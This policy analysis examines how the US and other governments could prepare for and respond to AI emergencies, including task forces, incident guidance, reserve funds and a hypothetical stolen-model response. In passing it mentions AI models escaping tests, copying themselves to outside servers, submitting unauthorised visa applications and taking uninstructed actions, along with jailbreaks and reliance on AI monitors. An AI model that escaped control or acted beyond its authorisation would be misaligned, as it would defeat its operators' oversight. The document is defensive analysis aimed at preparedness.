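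Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and leads it with Scott Kupor, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) head Andrew Ferguson and defence undersecretary Emil Michael. The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of AI models.

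Like Operation Warp Speed, the task force has leaders from existing agencies and is expected to end. It also started faster, with a charter 11 days after the announcement, whereas HHS and Defense took 21 days to sign their memorandum in 2020. But the task force mainly has to give advice, while Operation Warp Speed had billions of dollars to spend and vaccines to deliver. The task force's quick start is therefore weak evidence that the government could assemble an operational command as quickly.

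The task force's most useful legacy might be a reporting system. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael is to build a channel for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and *jailbreaks* (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). One of the first cases before the task force concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned the companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". But the White House said the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late.

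Ferguson's presence may give the warning some force, because the FTC can already act against companies that deceive consumers. It might be able to bring such a case against a company that publicly promises a safeguard and does not provide it, but the case would be slow and would come after the harm.

On 3 December the task force and the six companies (OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic and Nvidia) added deadlines to the accord, which had none. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) lists the main ones:

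- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form safety teams, hire external auditors, draft plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity, and publish a process for controls that stop models from reaching outside systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, an independent committee of each company's board is to have met, with minimum internal standards in place.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, also describes the accord as nonbinding. The companies have only four weeks to meet the first deadline, which is little time to hire an auditor and very little for the auditor to learn how a large AI company works.

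These measures could prevent some incidents and help companies notice others sooner, but they would not give the government anyone to send when a company asks for help. If the task force closes in February, a permanent agency will have to take over the reporting system. The CAG's transfer to HHS in 2021 suggests that this agency should start hiring before the task force closes.

### The permanent American agencies

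The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models has had three names in about three years. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It now appears to be called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. The centre has relied on companies to volunteer their models for testing and is not a regulator.

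The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is closer to an emergency service. It helps organisations that have suffered cyberattacks, and it can order civilian federal agencies, but generally not private companies, to fix their own systems. It lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025.

CISA has a general plan for large cyberattacks. The draft update it released for public comment (CISA, 2025) divides the work into four parts: helping victims protect their systems, pursuing the attackers, providing intelligence, and the victim's own response. CISA explains that the plan cannot be a step-by-step manual because every incident is different. The same reasoning supports building a command when the crisis comes, but CISA uses it to justify a flexible structure that exists beforehand.

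The plan should work reasonably well for an AI-enabled attack on a water plant, since the plant is the victim and the attackers are outsiders. It would work less well if a company's own model broke out of a test, because the company would be the source of the problem and might also be a victim.

In October 2026, CAISSI, CISA and the NSA published guidance for this second kind of incident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a *control incident* as one in which an AI system takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's rules or security measures. The definition covers more than hacking. A model that made unauthorised payments or operated machinery without permission would also count. The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices for companies, which include:

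- limiting each system's access to what its task requires;
- building ways to stop its activity quickly;
- running drills;
- keeping evidence;
- notifying the government.

According to CyberScoop, the agencies also want executives to take a larger part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing the risks. They warn companies not to rely only on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing. Chris Painter, the president of METR, had told Congress that month that companies relied almost entirely on AI monitoring because researchers have too much data to read themselves.

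NSA (2026) strongly encouraged all organisations that use such systems to adopt the practices. CyberScoop calls the guidance the government's most detailed advice on securing test environments. But it has two gaps that matter in an emergency. The definition excludes actions caused by a hostile person, for example by feeding a model malicious instructions, so it leaves out much of the misuse that governments fear. The agencies also leave a common severity scale for future work and advise each company to have its own scoring, so two companies could report similar incidents to the government, one as a minor fault and the other as a crisis.

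In November, CISA also gave its staff planning guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks, the country's preparedness and the agency's ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). The guidance covers threats to infrastructure in general, but a clear account of what the agency can and cannot do would also be useful in an AI emergency, as long as its staff practise using it.

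### What became of the AI Action Plan's measures

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration promised to build up the government's ability to respond to AI incidents. The plan included three measures for this purpose and, in a separate passage on cybersecurity, proposed an information-sharing centre. By the end of 2026 the government had clearly acted on only one of these four proposals.

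| Measure in the plan | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| NIST and CAISI to work with industry so that standards, practices and equipment for incident response teams cover AI | Partly carried out: voluntary guidance in October 2026; equipment unconfirmed |
| CISA to revise its incident playbooks for AI and have agencies' security chiefs consult their AI chiefs and CAISI | Unconfirmed |
| Defense, Homeland Security and the intelligence director to encourage the sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities | Under way in a different form: the task force plans a reporting system |
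| Homeland Security to set up a centre where companies and the government share information on AI security threats | Unconfirmed |

Even a full revision of the playbooks would have limited effect. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) gives civilian federal agencies a standard procedure for incidents on their own networks. CISA suggests that other organisations might find later versions useful, but AI companies have no duty to follow them. A revision would therefore help most if an AI system at a federal agency failed or came under attack.

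The October guidance matters more because it addresses the companies that build the most capable systems. It took 15 months to appear and came after the summer's incidents. If the agencies had published it in the spring, some companies might have had better controls on their tests, although nobody can say how many would have adopted voluntary advice before the incidents gave them a reason to.

### Why a duty to report is not a response

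California, New York and the European Union have gone further than the US government by requiring AI companies to report serious incidents within set deadlines, though New York's law is not due to take effect until January 2027. These duties improve working links because an official will at least know that an incident has happened.

Someone has to act on a report once it arrives. Suppose a company tells California at midnight that a model has copied itself to rented servers in another country. The report goes to the state's emergency office, which has long experience with fires and earthquakes. An official there would need to understand the report, decide how urgent it is, find the servers' owner and persuade it to disconnect them. A reporting law does not provide the specialists or foreign contacts for this, and a state cannot give orders to a company abroad.

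The same is true of cyberattacks. In 2022, Congress passed a law to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious attacks to CISA. More than four years later, the detailed rule was still awaiting White House review, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Meanwhile, CISA expanded its existing form to collect more detail about attackers' methods. After a reporting law passes, it can therefore take years before the government receives the required reports and can act on them.

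Reports are still worth having because a government that reads them over several years can learn which failures are common and which companies notice them late. This would help it design exercises and rules. The staff who read the reports would also be the natural people to call in an emergency, if the government employs enough of them.

### Britain, the European Union, China and Australia

Britain has one of the strongest groups of specialists in its AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. The institute is part of the science and technology department, tests new models by agreement with their developers, and had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. Its everyday work uses many of the skills an emergency would require, and in the pandemic that overlap was the best sign of readiness. But it is a research body and has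 no statutory power to stop a model or inspect a company that refuses to cooperate.

The European Union has more legal power. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, has more than 100 staff and supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, fine its provider and, if necessary, restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. These are regulatory powers, so using them involves procedures that protect companies from arbitrary decisions but take time. The AI Office would probably be more useful before an emergency, or during one that lasted months, than in the first hours of one.

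China's national emergency plan, which the leadership revised in early 2025, names AI among the risks that officials should prepare for. This can matter a good deal in a centralised state, because local governments and ministries write their own plans to match the national one. Naming AI in the plan authorises officials to prepare, but it does not show that any office has specialists on call or has rehearsed with China's AI companies.

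Australia has chosen not to create a separate arrangement for AI emergencies. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relies on the Australian Government Crisis Management Framework, which assigns responsibilities to ministers and agencies for crises of every kind. This avoids the cost of a new body, and officials already know the framework from floods and fires. The objection is that a general framework can assign responsibilities but cannot supply people who understand the AI system that has failed. Australia has more specific plans for pandemics and cyberattacks, so it evidently does not consider the general framework sufficient for those.

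The table sorts these bodies and plans by the four things a response needs. "Unconfirmed" means there is no good public evidence either way.

| Body or plan | Legal power | Money | People | Working links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Advisory; accord is voluntary | Separate budget unconfirmed | Four leaders from existing agencies | Direct contact with six companies; reporting system planned |
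| CAISSI (US) | No regulatory power | Part of NIST's budget | Specialists in testing AI | Voluntary testing |
| CISA (US) | Orders to civilian federal agencies | Permanent budget | Incident responders, after heavy losses in 2025 | Infrastructure operators |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | No statutory power over companies | About £66 million in 2025 | Specialists in testing AI | Voluntary testing |
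| AI Office (EU) | Information, fines, restrictions on models | Part of the Commission's budget | More than 100, mostly for supervision and policy | Compulsory reports |
| National emergency plan (China) | State emergency powers | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Ministries and local governments; links with AI companies unconfirmed |
| Crisis Management Framework (Australia) | Existing powers of ministers | Existing budgets | General crisis staff | Federal and state agencies |

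No row is strong in all four columns. The bodies that understand AI models best have little power to give orders, and the one with the clearest power over AI companies is a regulator. A government could close some of these gaps without creating a new organisation, for instance by agreeing in advance that testing specialists will join the cyber responders in an emergency. The American agencies have already written guidance together.

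### The case for an AI emergency unit

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues made an early and detailed case for federal preparation. They proposed a permanent AI emergency response unit, in addition to the interviews, hotline and resident inspectors that would provide warning. The unit would forecast which dangerous capabilities AI systems might soon have, coordinate with other departments, and alert national security advisers when an emergency began. The government would also write plans for specific scenarios, hold regular drills, and decide in advance what each agency would be responsible for. Wasil and colleagues noted that the National Preparedness Report, the government's regular assessment of the country's readiness for disasters, did not cover risks from AI.

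Their model was the federal government's preparation for terrorism and pandemics, where officials plan without knowing exactly what will happen or when. They cited the White House pandemic office as one example, but that office may now have no staff, and an AI unit could end up the same way.

Two years later, the government has taken up some of these ideas in a weaker form. The planned reporting system would serve part of the hotline's purpose. Wasil and colleagues wanted government inspectors with privileged access to information, but companies have instead agreed to hire external auditors, who would work for the companies. The October guidance recommends that companies run drills but doesn't commit the government to running any. The closest equivalent to the proposed unit is a task force that is supposed to finish in February.

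Responsibility within the government also seems unsettled. In September, Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission*, called for clear federal accountability for the risks that autonomous AI poses to critical infrastructure. The task force was still working on the question in December. Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, write that its remit reportedly includes how the government should respond to AI incidents. They want it to prepare a defence in case other safeguards fail, because they think the wider argument over safety and innovation is unlikely to end soon.

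Other proposals cover emergencies that involve more than one country. Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, argued in 2024 that American departments should also plan for AI catastrophes that begin abroad. Caroline Jeanmaire of The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, argued in *Time* in 2025 that governments needed to agree on who would declare an international AI emergency and how they would keep in contact if normal communications failed. Such agreements would cost little compared with a staffed unit, and governments could hardly negotiate them during an emergency.

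### Mengesha's explanation for the lack of preparation

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, suggests that so little of this exists because most work on AI safety tries to prevent harm. AI companies' policies, for example, say which test results would make the company strengthen security or delay a release, but much less about what the company, its cloud provider and the government would each do if a dangerous model escaped anyway.

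His explanation is that a company that slows its work or pays for standby capacity bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit of a better response, so each company has a reason to let others pay. Each also has a reason to stay vague, because a published commitment would limit its managers' choices and weaken its position in negotiations with regulators and competitors.

Underfunding can then lead to further underfunding. Useful warning indicators require constant data collection and skilled analysts. Without steady money, they become occasional check-ins that warn nobody, which makes further spending look even less worthwhile. Mengesha is writing mainly about AI companies, but the reserve vaccine factories went through a very similar cycle.

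He also cites experiments in which players must jointly contribute enough money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When the players do not know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among those who want it to succeed. AI companies and governments face a similar uncertainty because they disagree about which capabilities would be dangerous. The comparison supports his argument but does not prove it, because a laboratory game is only a rough guide to how a few large companies behave when they meet repeatedly and can talk to one another.

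Mengesha's remedy is a *scenario response registry*. A public authority would keep a library of possible emergencies, chosen by an independent panel. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans in a standard form, stating what they would do in each emergency and with what resources. The authority would then compare the plans and look for gaps.

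Suppose a company plans for its cloud provider to disconnect the affected servers if a model escapes. The provider plans to act on a government order, and the responsible agency plans to wait for the company's assessment. Each plan looks sensible alone, but together they leave everyone waiting. The authority could find this problem before an emergency instead of during one.

The registry could fail if companies file plans they do not mean to follow. Mengesha proposes to reward good plans with easier access to government contracts or public computing resources. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they did not act as promised. He thinks openness about plans might substantially improve coordination even without legal commitments.

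That may be too hopeful. Somebody has to judge whether plans are good, keep the scenarios current and notice when a company's engineers could not carry out the plan it filed. The authority would need expert staff even in years without an emergency, so it would be a standing body and would face the same shortage of money that Mengesha describes. It would still probably cost less than a full emergency command. The proposal's clearest benefit, finding plans that do not fit together, also depends less on enforcement than its other parts do.

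### New department, existing agencies or neither

The most ambitious American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill had not become law by early December. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the ban would criminalize some existing AI systems.

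Whether a department would help in an emergency is a separate question from the dispute over the ban. A department created by law would be harder to close than H-CORE was to shrink, and its head would sit in the cabinet. But it would spend its first years hiring staff and dividing responsibilities with CISA, NIST and the intelligence agencies. If Congress also had it enforce a pause, that work could easily take up most of its staff's time. The companies it investigated might also be slower to confide in its emergency staff.

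Others would build on existing agencies. A report described in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) proposes designating the AI industry as critical infrastructure, with CISA as its lead agency. Energy and water already have this status, which gives an industry a permanent federal contact and access to government services and tools. The main advantage is speed, because CISA already has responders and a general plan. The obvious weakness is that CISA has lost staff, so giving it more duties could strengthen its legal position while making it less ready to respond.

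*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would divide the work among more agencies. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. They would publish the levels within six months, and independent examiners inside the companies would check compliance. The proposal takes its examples from nuclear sites, laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and weapons factories, where Defense Department staff oversee production as it happens. It is mostly a plan for prevention, but it would also supply a common measure of danger and outsiders who know a company's systems before anything goes wrong, both of which the October guidance lacks.

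The administration argues that stronger regulation would slow a successful industry. That argument concerns rules for ordinary times and applies less to emergency staff, who need not approve a product before its release. Resident inspectors and powers to stop a model are closer to what the administration opposes. A government that shares its view could still pay for a small response team and exercises.

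The industry might do some of this itself. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body would have good technical knowledge and could update its standards faster than a legislature, but it would also have an interest in calling incidents minor. According to CyberScoop, critics already complain that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few little-known private organisations to test their models and respond to incidents. CyberScoop has also covered a bill to create a federal body to investigate AI-driven hacks. It could check the industry's account of an incident, but would normally begin work after the emergency was over.

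Operation Warp Speed seems to have little influence on this debate. Most of the proposals are for preparation before an emergency, while the administration has created a temporary task force to decide how much preparation it wants. The specialists, reports and agreements that the task force leaves behind in February will matter more than whether it survives.

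## Triggers, reserves and end dates: designs that combine the two

A government can keep in place the parts of a response that take longest to build, such as trained staff and agreements with companies, and appoint a commander only when an emergency begins. The United States already does some of this for cyberattacks and epidemics, and its experience shows how each arrangement works and tends to fail.

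### Triggers

A *trigger* is a condition, fixed in advance, that activates emergency powers or a reserve. The closest American model for AI is Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), the Obama administration's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016). Agencies handle most cyber incidents through their normal procedures. A *significant* incident is one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, or the public's confidence, civil liberties, health or safety. The government responds to a significant incident by forming a temporary Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which can happen in three ways:

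- The White House can order it, through the National Security Council's senior committees or the Cyber Response Group, a standing panel of officials from across the government.
- Two or more agencies that regularly sit on that panel can request it.
- It must form if the incident affects a company on a list kept by the Secretary of Homeland Security, covering infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country.

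The FBI then leads the pursuit of the attackers, the Department of Homeland Security leads efforts to help victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads the intelligence work.

Agencies must stay prepared between incidents, even though each coordination group is temporary. The Obama administration's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) required each agency on the panel to choose and train a senior executive for this work, keep a group of qualified staff, hold exercises, and write procedures for incidents too large for its normal capacity. A coordination group dissolves once a single agency can manage what remains. The panel's chair must then receive a report on the response within 30 days.

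The government has used this process for at least two major breaches. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* reports that the National Security Council activated it after the SolarWinds breach, in which attackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software. The resulting group formed in December 2020, within days of the public disclosure, and stood down the following April. Another group reportedly formed on 8 October 2024, after Chinese hackers broke into American telephone companies, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). It was meeting daily in early December, when the White House confirmed that the hackers had compromised at least eight companies, according to Axios' *At least 8 U.S. telcos compromised in Chinese hack, White House says* (2024).

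Both groups assembled far faster than Operation Warp Speed did, but both started late. The SolarWinds attackers had been sending out their code since the spring of 2020, and the telephone hacks had gone on for about two years. Officials could hardly have used the trigger sooner, because they did not know about the attacks. When the second group formed, investigators had not yet found how the hackers got in, which made it hard to remove them, according to The Nightly's *White House forms emergency team to deal with China espionage hack*.

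PPD-41 as written would cover some AI emergencies. It defines an incident as an event on a computer network that endangers systems or the information on them, whether or not a human attacker caused it. The theft of a model would qualify, and so would a model's escape into another company's servers, but using a downloaded model to design a pathogen probably would not.

The automatic trigger is less certain to apply to an AI company. A proposal to designate AI as critical infrastructure, which CyberScoop covered in August 2026, would bring the industry closer to qualifying. But designating the whole industry would not be enough, because the directive's trigger depends on the secretary's list of particular companies. Agencies could still form a group by request.

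### Reserve money

Without a reserve, officials have to look for money while an emergency is growing. HHS officials told GAO that when Zika spread in 2016, the department needed time to find funds for its immediate needs and eventually took some from another program. Congress created the Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund at the CDC in 2018.

The CDC can use its Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund only if the Secretary of HHS declares a public health emergency or determines that an infectious disease emergency could be imminent and could affect national security or Americans' health, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026). The second condition is valuable because it lets the CDC spend money before an outbreak becomes an emergency.

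From fiscal 2020 to May 2023 the CDC committed $211 million from the fund: about $104 million for COVID-19, $77 million for mpox and $29 million for Ebola. The money paid for diagnostic tests and airport screening, among other things. HHS officials told GAO that having flexible money ready had helped the CDC respond before outbreaks got worse.

The fund held $541.3 million in March 2026, but most of that is left over from the last crisis. Before the pandemic, Congress had put in $135 million and authorised a transfer of $30 million out, leaving about $105 million. The CDC committed almost exactly that amount to COVID-19 in fiscal 2020. Congress added $600 million in March 2020, and the balance has stayed between $500 million and about $600 million in the figures published since. Regular appropriations averaged $23 million a year from 2021 to 2026. At that rate, building up the present balance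 would take more than 20 years.

Even $541 million is only about 5 percent of the almost $10 billion that Congress directed to Operation Warp Speed. The fund can pay for the first weeks of a response while Congress considers a larger sum, but it cannot replace that larger appropriation.

Congress can create a reserve and then leave it nearly empty, as it did with another HHS reserve, the Public Health Emergency Fund. It established the fund in 1983 for emergencies of every kind, including hurricanes and nuclear accidents. The fund's legal conditions are similar to those of the CDC's fund, but it had received no money for more than 25 years when GAO examined it in 2023. The secretary still has the authority to use the fund, but its balance in 2026 was $56,508.

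The U.S. Code also provides a reserve for cyberattacks, the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund. The Secretary of Homeland Security can declare a significant incident if one has happened or is imminent and other resources are probably insufficient. The declaration allows the fund to pay for investigators, technical help and replacement equipment. The secretary can also use the fund in advance to sign standby contracts with private incident responders.

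CISA does not seem to have drawn on much of this money. OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2025) shows that $19.95 million provided for fiscal 2022 was expected to be still available on 1 October 2025. OpenOMB's records list the same amount for 2023 and 2024. Those three years should have left about $60 million for an emergency. But the almost untouched balance suggests that CISA had not used this money for standby contracts, so it might have to start negotiating with responders during an emergency.

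### Agreements signed in advance

BARDA can avoid such negotiations by using its Rapid Response Partnership Vehicle, the consortium through which it made its later Project NextGen awards. Companies join and accept general terms in advance, so when BARDA needs a product, it can ask members for proposals and negotiate only the particular project. The arrangement covers everything from early development to purchasing and building factories, according to Van Arnum's *US Gov't Winding Down Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development* (2025).

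A framework like this shortens one part of the work, but it cannot make officials decide quickly. NextGen's largest vaccine award still came fourteen months after the program's launch. The framework also does not oblige the government to buy anything. The consortium survived the mRNA cancellations of August 2025, but HHS dropped some proposals that had come through it. A company that has spent months on a rejected proposal may be slower to answer the next request.

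An equivalent for AI would have to cover access as well as purchases. An AI company could agree to keep an engineer on call, preserve its logs and give government testers a secure copy of a model within hours. A cloud provider could agree on what evidence it needs before it disconnects a customer's servers, and who will pay if that evidence is wrong. It would be best to settle liability before an emergency, mainly because lawyers could argue about it for weeks.

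### Reserve people

A reserve of people works in a similar way. The government recruits experts who have other jobs, trains them for a few days each year and calls them up when it needs them. The US Public Health Service, a uniformed corps of health professionals, has such a reserve, called the Ready Reserve. For fiscal 2024, HHS requested $14 million for the reserve, $4 million for a full-time emergency strike team and $2 million for training and readiness.

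A roster is much cheaper than a permanent staff. If a government paid 100 AI specialists $1,500 a day for 15 days of training a year, it would spend $2.25 million, plus the cost of security clearances and of staff to run the roster. A hundred full-time employees would cost about $22 million a year at ASPR's average of $221,000 per post.

The usual weakness of a reserve is that its members are already busy in an emergency. A nurse called up in a pandemic probably leaves a hospital that also needs her. This problem would be worse for AI because so many of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them. If someone stole a model from one of those companies, the company would want its own staff working on the theft and would not want a competitor's staff reading its records. An AI reserve would therefore have to recruit largely from universities, national laboratories,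 independent testing organisations and people who have recently left the industry.

Chatham House, a research institute in London, suggests forming rapid-response teams from the AI safety institutes of allied countries. These institutes already do joint research and have agreements with the large AI companies. But a crisis affecting several countries at once would leave each with fewer people to lend.

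### End dates and rising majorities

American emergencies seldom end on their automatic end dates, because presidents can renew them. Bruce Ackerman's rule of rising majorities would let the legislature decide on renewals instead. In his 2004 version, the executive can act alone only briefly, until the legislature can vote. A simple majority can then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months require 60 percent of the vote, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent.

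The idea is that only a real emergency, not a merely convenient one, will persuade members of the opposition. At the final stage, 21 of the 100 US senators could end the emergency. This protects a minority from a government that wants to keep its powers, but it also lets a small group demand something unrelated in return for its votes.

South Africa's constitution has a milder form of the rule. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. A majority of members can approve the first extension, and later ones need 60 percent. In March 2020, the government responded to COVID-19 by declaring a national state of disaster instead. It did so under an ordinary law that let a minister extend the state of disaster month by month, and kept it in force until April 2022. Unlike a state of disaster, a state of emergency allows the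 government to suspend some constitutional rights, but a strict renewal rule does little to limit a government that can do what it wants under an easier one.

Under American cyber law, a declaration of a significant incident lasts up to 120 days, and the Secretary of Homeland Security can renew it without a vote in Congress. The secretary must publish each renewal within 72 hours and explain it to congressional committees. Under the U.S. Code, these powers expire on 15 November 2028, but the money authorised for the fund that a declaration opens is available only until 30 September 2028. Unless Congress acts, the fund will have no usable money for about the last six weeks before the powers expire.

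### Choosing the successor at the start

A coordination group under PPD-41 needs almost no succession plan. Its members never leave their agencies, and those agencies keep control of their own staff and equipment, so everyone can return to normal work when the group dissolves. But a command that hires people, signs contracts and builds data systems will leave unfinished work that someone has to take over.

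The CAG had a fixed closing date, but HHS was still recruiting senior people for its successor two months beforehand. The founding document of a future command could name the office that will take over its work, the number of posts that office will need and the budget line that will pay for them. The office could send staff to work inside the command from the first month, so that they see why it makes its decisions and don't need everything explained in the last few weeks.

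This would probably have helped HHS in 2021, but it would not have saved H-CORE's budget line four years later. A plan can secure a successor's funding for the first year or two, for instance by setting aside part of the emergency money. Later budgets depend on Congress and the administration then in office.

A command may also choose the wrong office, because nobody knows at the start exactly what the command will end up doing. The CAG, for example, took on the distribution of treatments only four months before it closed. The founding document should therefore set a date, perhaps after 90 days, for the command to review its choice.

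### A stolen model, from report to closure

Suppose that in January 2027 an American AI company discovers that someone has copied the weights of its newest model, which is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. The table shows how a response that uses all of these devices might unfold, with illustrative timings.

| Day | Step | Who decides, and under what power | What must exist beforehand |
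|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company reports the theft | The company, mostly voluntarily; California's 24-hour deadline applies only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Logs that reveal the copying; an official who answers at night |
| 0 | A coordination group forms | Two agencies, under PPD-41 | Trained senior executives; AI testers on the contact list |
| 2 | A declaration opens the cyber fund | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the National Cyber Director, under federal law | Money; standby contracts |
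| 2 | Outside experts start work | The head of CISA, under reserve contracts that the government would have to create | Clearances; checks for conflicts of interest; secure access to the model |
| 10 | A commander takes over | The president, by an order that relies on the agencies' existing powers | A draft order that names deputies and a successor office |
| 10–120 | Organisations repair their software | CISA for civilian federal agencies; other owners for their own systems | Agreements with software companies and cloud providers |
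| 120 | The declaration continues or lapses | The secretary alone under present law; Congress under a rule like Ackerman's | A timetable for the vote |
| 200 | The command closes | The president, after the successor office confirms that it is ready | Funded posts, with staff who have worked in the command |

The experts would first run the company's own copy of the model to find the software flaws that the thieves could find with the stolen copy. Software makers could then repair the most dangerous flaws first. This is the main benefit of a fast start, but it depends on access to the model, and the government has no clear general power to demand a copy from an unwilling company.

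The company and the government might soon disagree about secrecy. Under PPD-41, officials generally let the victim of an incident decide when to tell other companies and the public. That is reasonable when only the victim is at risk. Here, hospitals and banks would need a warning within days, while the company might want to protect its reputation or avoid helping the thieves. A prior agreement could specify which facts officials may share immediately, without naming the company.

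The coordination group might be enough if the thieves do nothing for several months. In this example, the president appoints a commander on day 10 because attackers have started using the model against hospitals and the agencies disagree about which repairs should come first. The group could not settle that dispute by giving orders, since PPD-41 leaves each agency in control of its own people. The commander could settle it but would still have no power to make a private cloud provider disconnect a server.

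Chatham House recommends that governments create emergency powers in advance, including rapid requests for data and temporary restrictions on how a system operates. A trigger would activate these powers automatically, and courts and transparency rules would limit their use. Congress would have to pass a law to create them, and it could debate the limits more carefully in an ordinary year than in the week after an attack on hospitals.

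### How the design could fail

*A trigger set too high or too low.* Mengesha points out that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. No single threshold avoids both, but different measures can have different thresholds. Let q be the probability that an emergency is real, B the harm prevented by acting now if it is, and F the cost of acting if it is not. Acting is worthwhile when

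q × B > (1 − q) × F, or q > F / (B + F).

Suppose that convening a coordination group needlessly costs $1 million, and that convening it in a real emergency prevents $100 million of harm. The government should convene it whenever the probability of a real emergency is above about 1 percent. Suspending a widely used AI model by mistake might cost $500 million. If a justified suspension would prevent $1 billion of harm, the threshold is about 33 percent. A government should therefore make it very easy to convene the group and much harder to suspend a model. American cyber policy already partly follows this pattern, because two agencies can convene a coordination group but only a cabinet secretary can open the fund.

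The hardest objection to answer is that a reserve could be cut in quiet years, given the $56,508 in the older health fund. CISA's staffing is under pressure too. Its budget request for fiscal 2027 would eliminate 301 vacant posts and take roughly $29 million from two programs for working with other organisations, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA said that none of the posts was critical to its mission and that it could recover the $29 million through more efficient contracts. That may be true of its normal work, but an agency also draws on spare posts and working relationships when an emergency exceeds its normal capacity.

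Money that stays available for several years is easier to protect than salaries, because Congress has to act to take it back. When Congress reclaimed unspent pandemic money in 2023, it spared the sums already transferred to the CDC's reserve fund, according to the Congressional Research Service. A combined design still has the funding problem of standing bodies, but it needs less money each year. A government could also test its reserve staff with an unannounced call-up every year and publish how many people responded. Legislators could then at least see how much a budget cut had weakened the reserve.

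*Unclear command.* PPD-41 names three lead agencies and no overall commander. The director of national intelligence chairs the AI task force, but under the directive his office leads only on intelligence. In a theft like the one above, officials could reasonably disagree about whether he or the Department of Homeland Security was in charge. The National Cyber Director, whom the secretary must consult before making a declaration, was also leaving the government in November 2026. *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026) reports that he had clashed with other officials over AI security.

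Written roles help only if people have rehearsed them. By 2023, audits had been finding weaknesses in HHS's emergency work for more than a decade. That year GAO reported that, among other failings, the department had not consistently established clear responsibilities and tested them in exercises. The draft order for an AI command should name the official who takes charge if the president has not chosen anyone within a day. That official should also lead the exercises.

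A secretary could truthfully say at every renewal that the threat from a stolen model continued, because the model remains dangerous for as long as somebody has a copy. If each renewal also lasted 120 days, five would be enough to extend a declaration made in January 2027 until the law itself expires in November 2028. PPD-41 has a better test, which closes a coordination group when one agency can handle the remaining work, even if the danger continues. A command could use the same test and pass the long task of watching for the stolen model to its successor.

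The special powers need a stricter renewal rule than the staff do. Congress could fund the experts and the repair work through an ordinary budget, and require a larger majority at each renewal only for powers such as restricting a company's systems. A minority could then block a renewal and end those powers without removing the staff who were helping hospitals. The law would also have to forbid the government from using the same powers under another declaration, or officials could avoid the vote as South Africa's government did.
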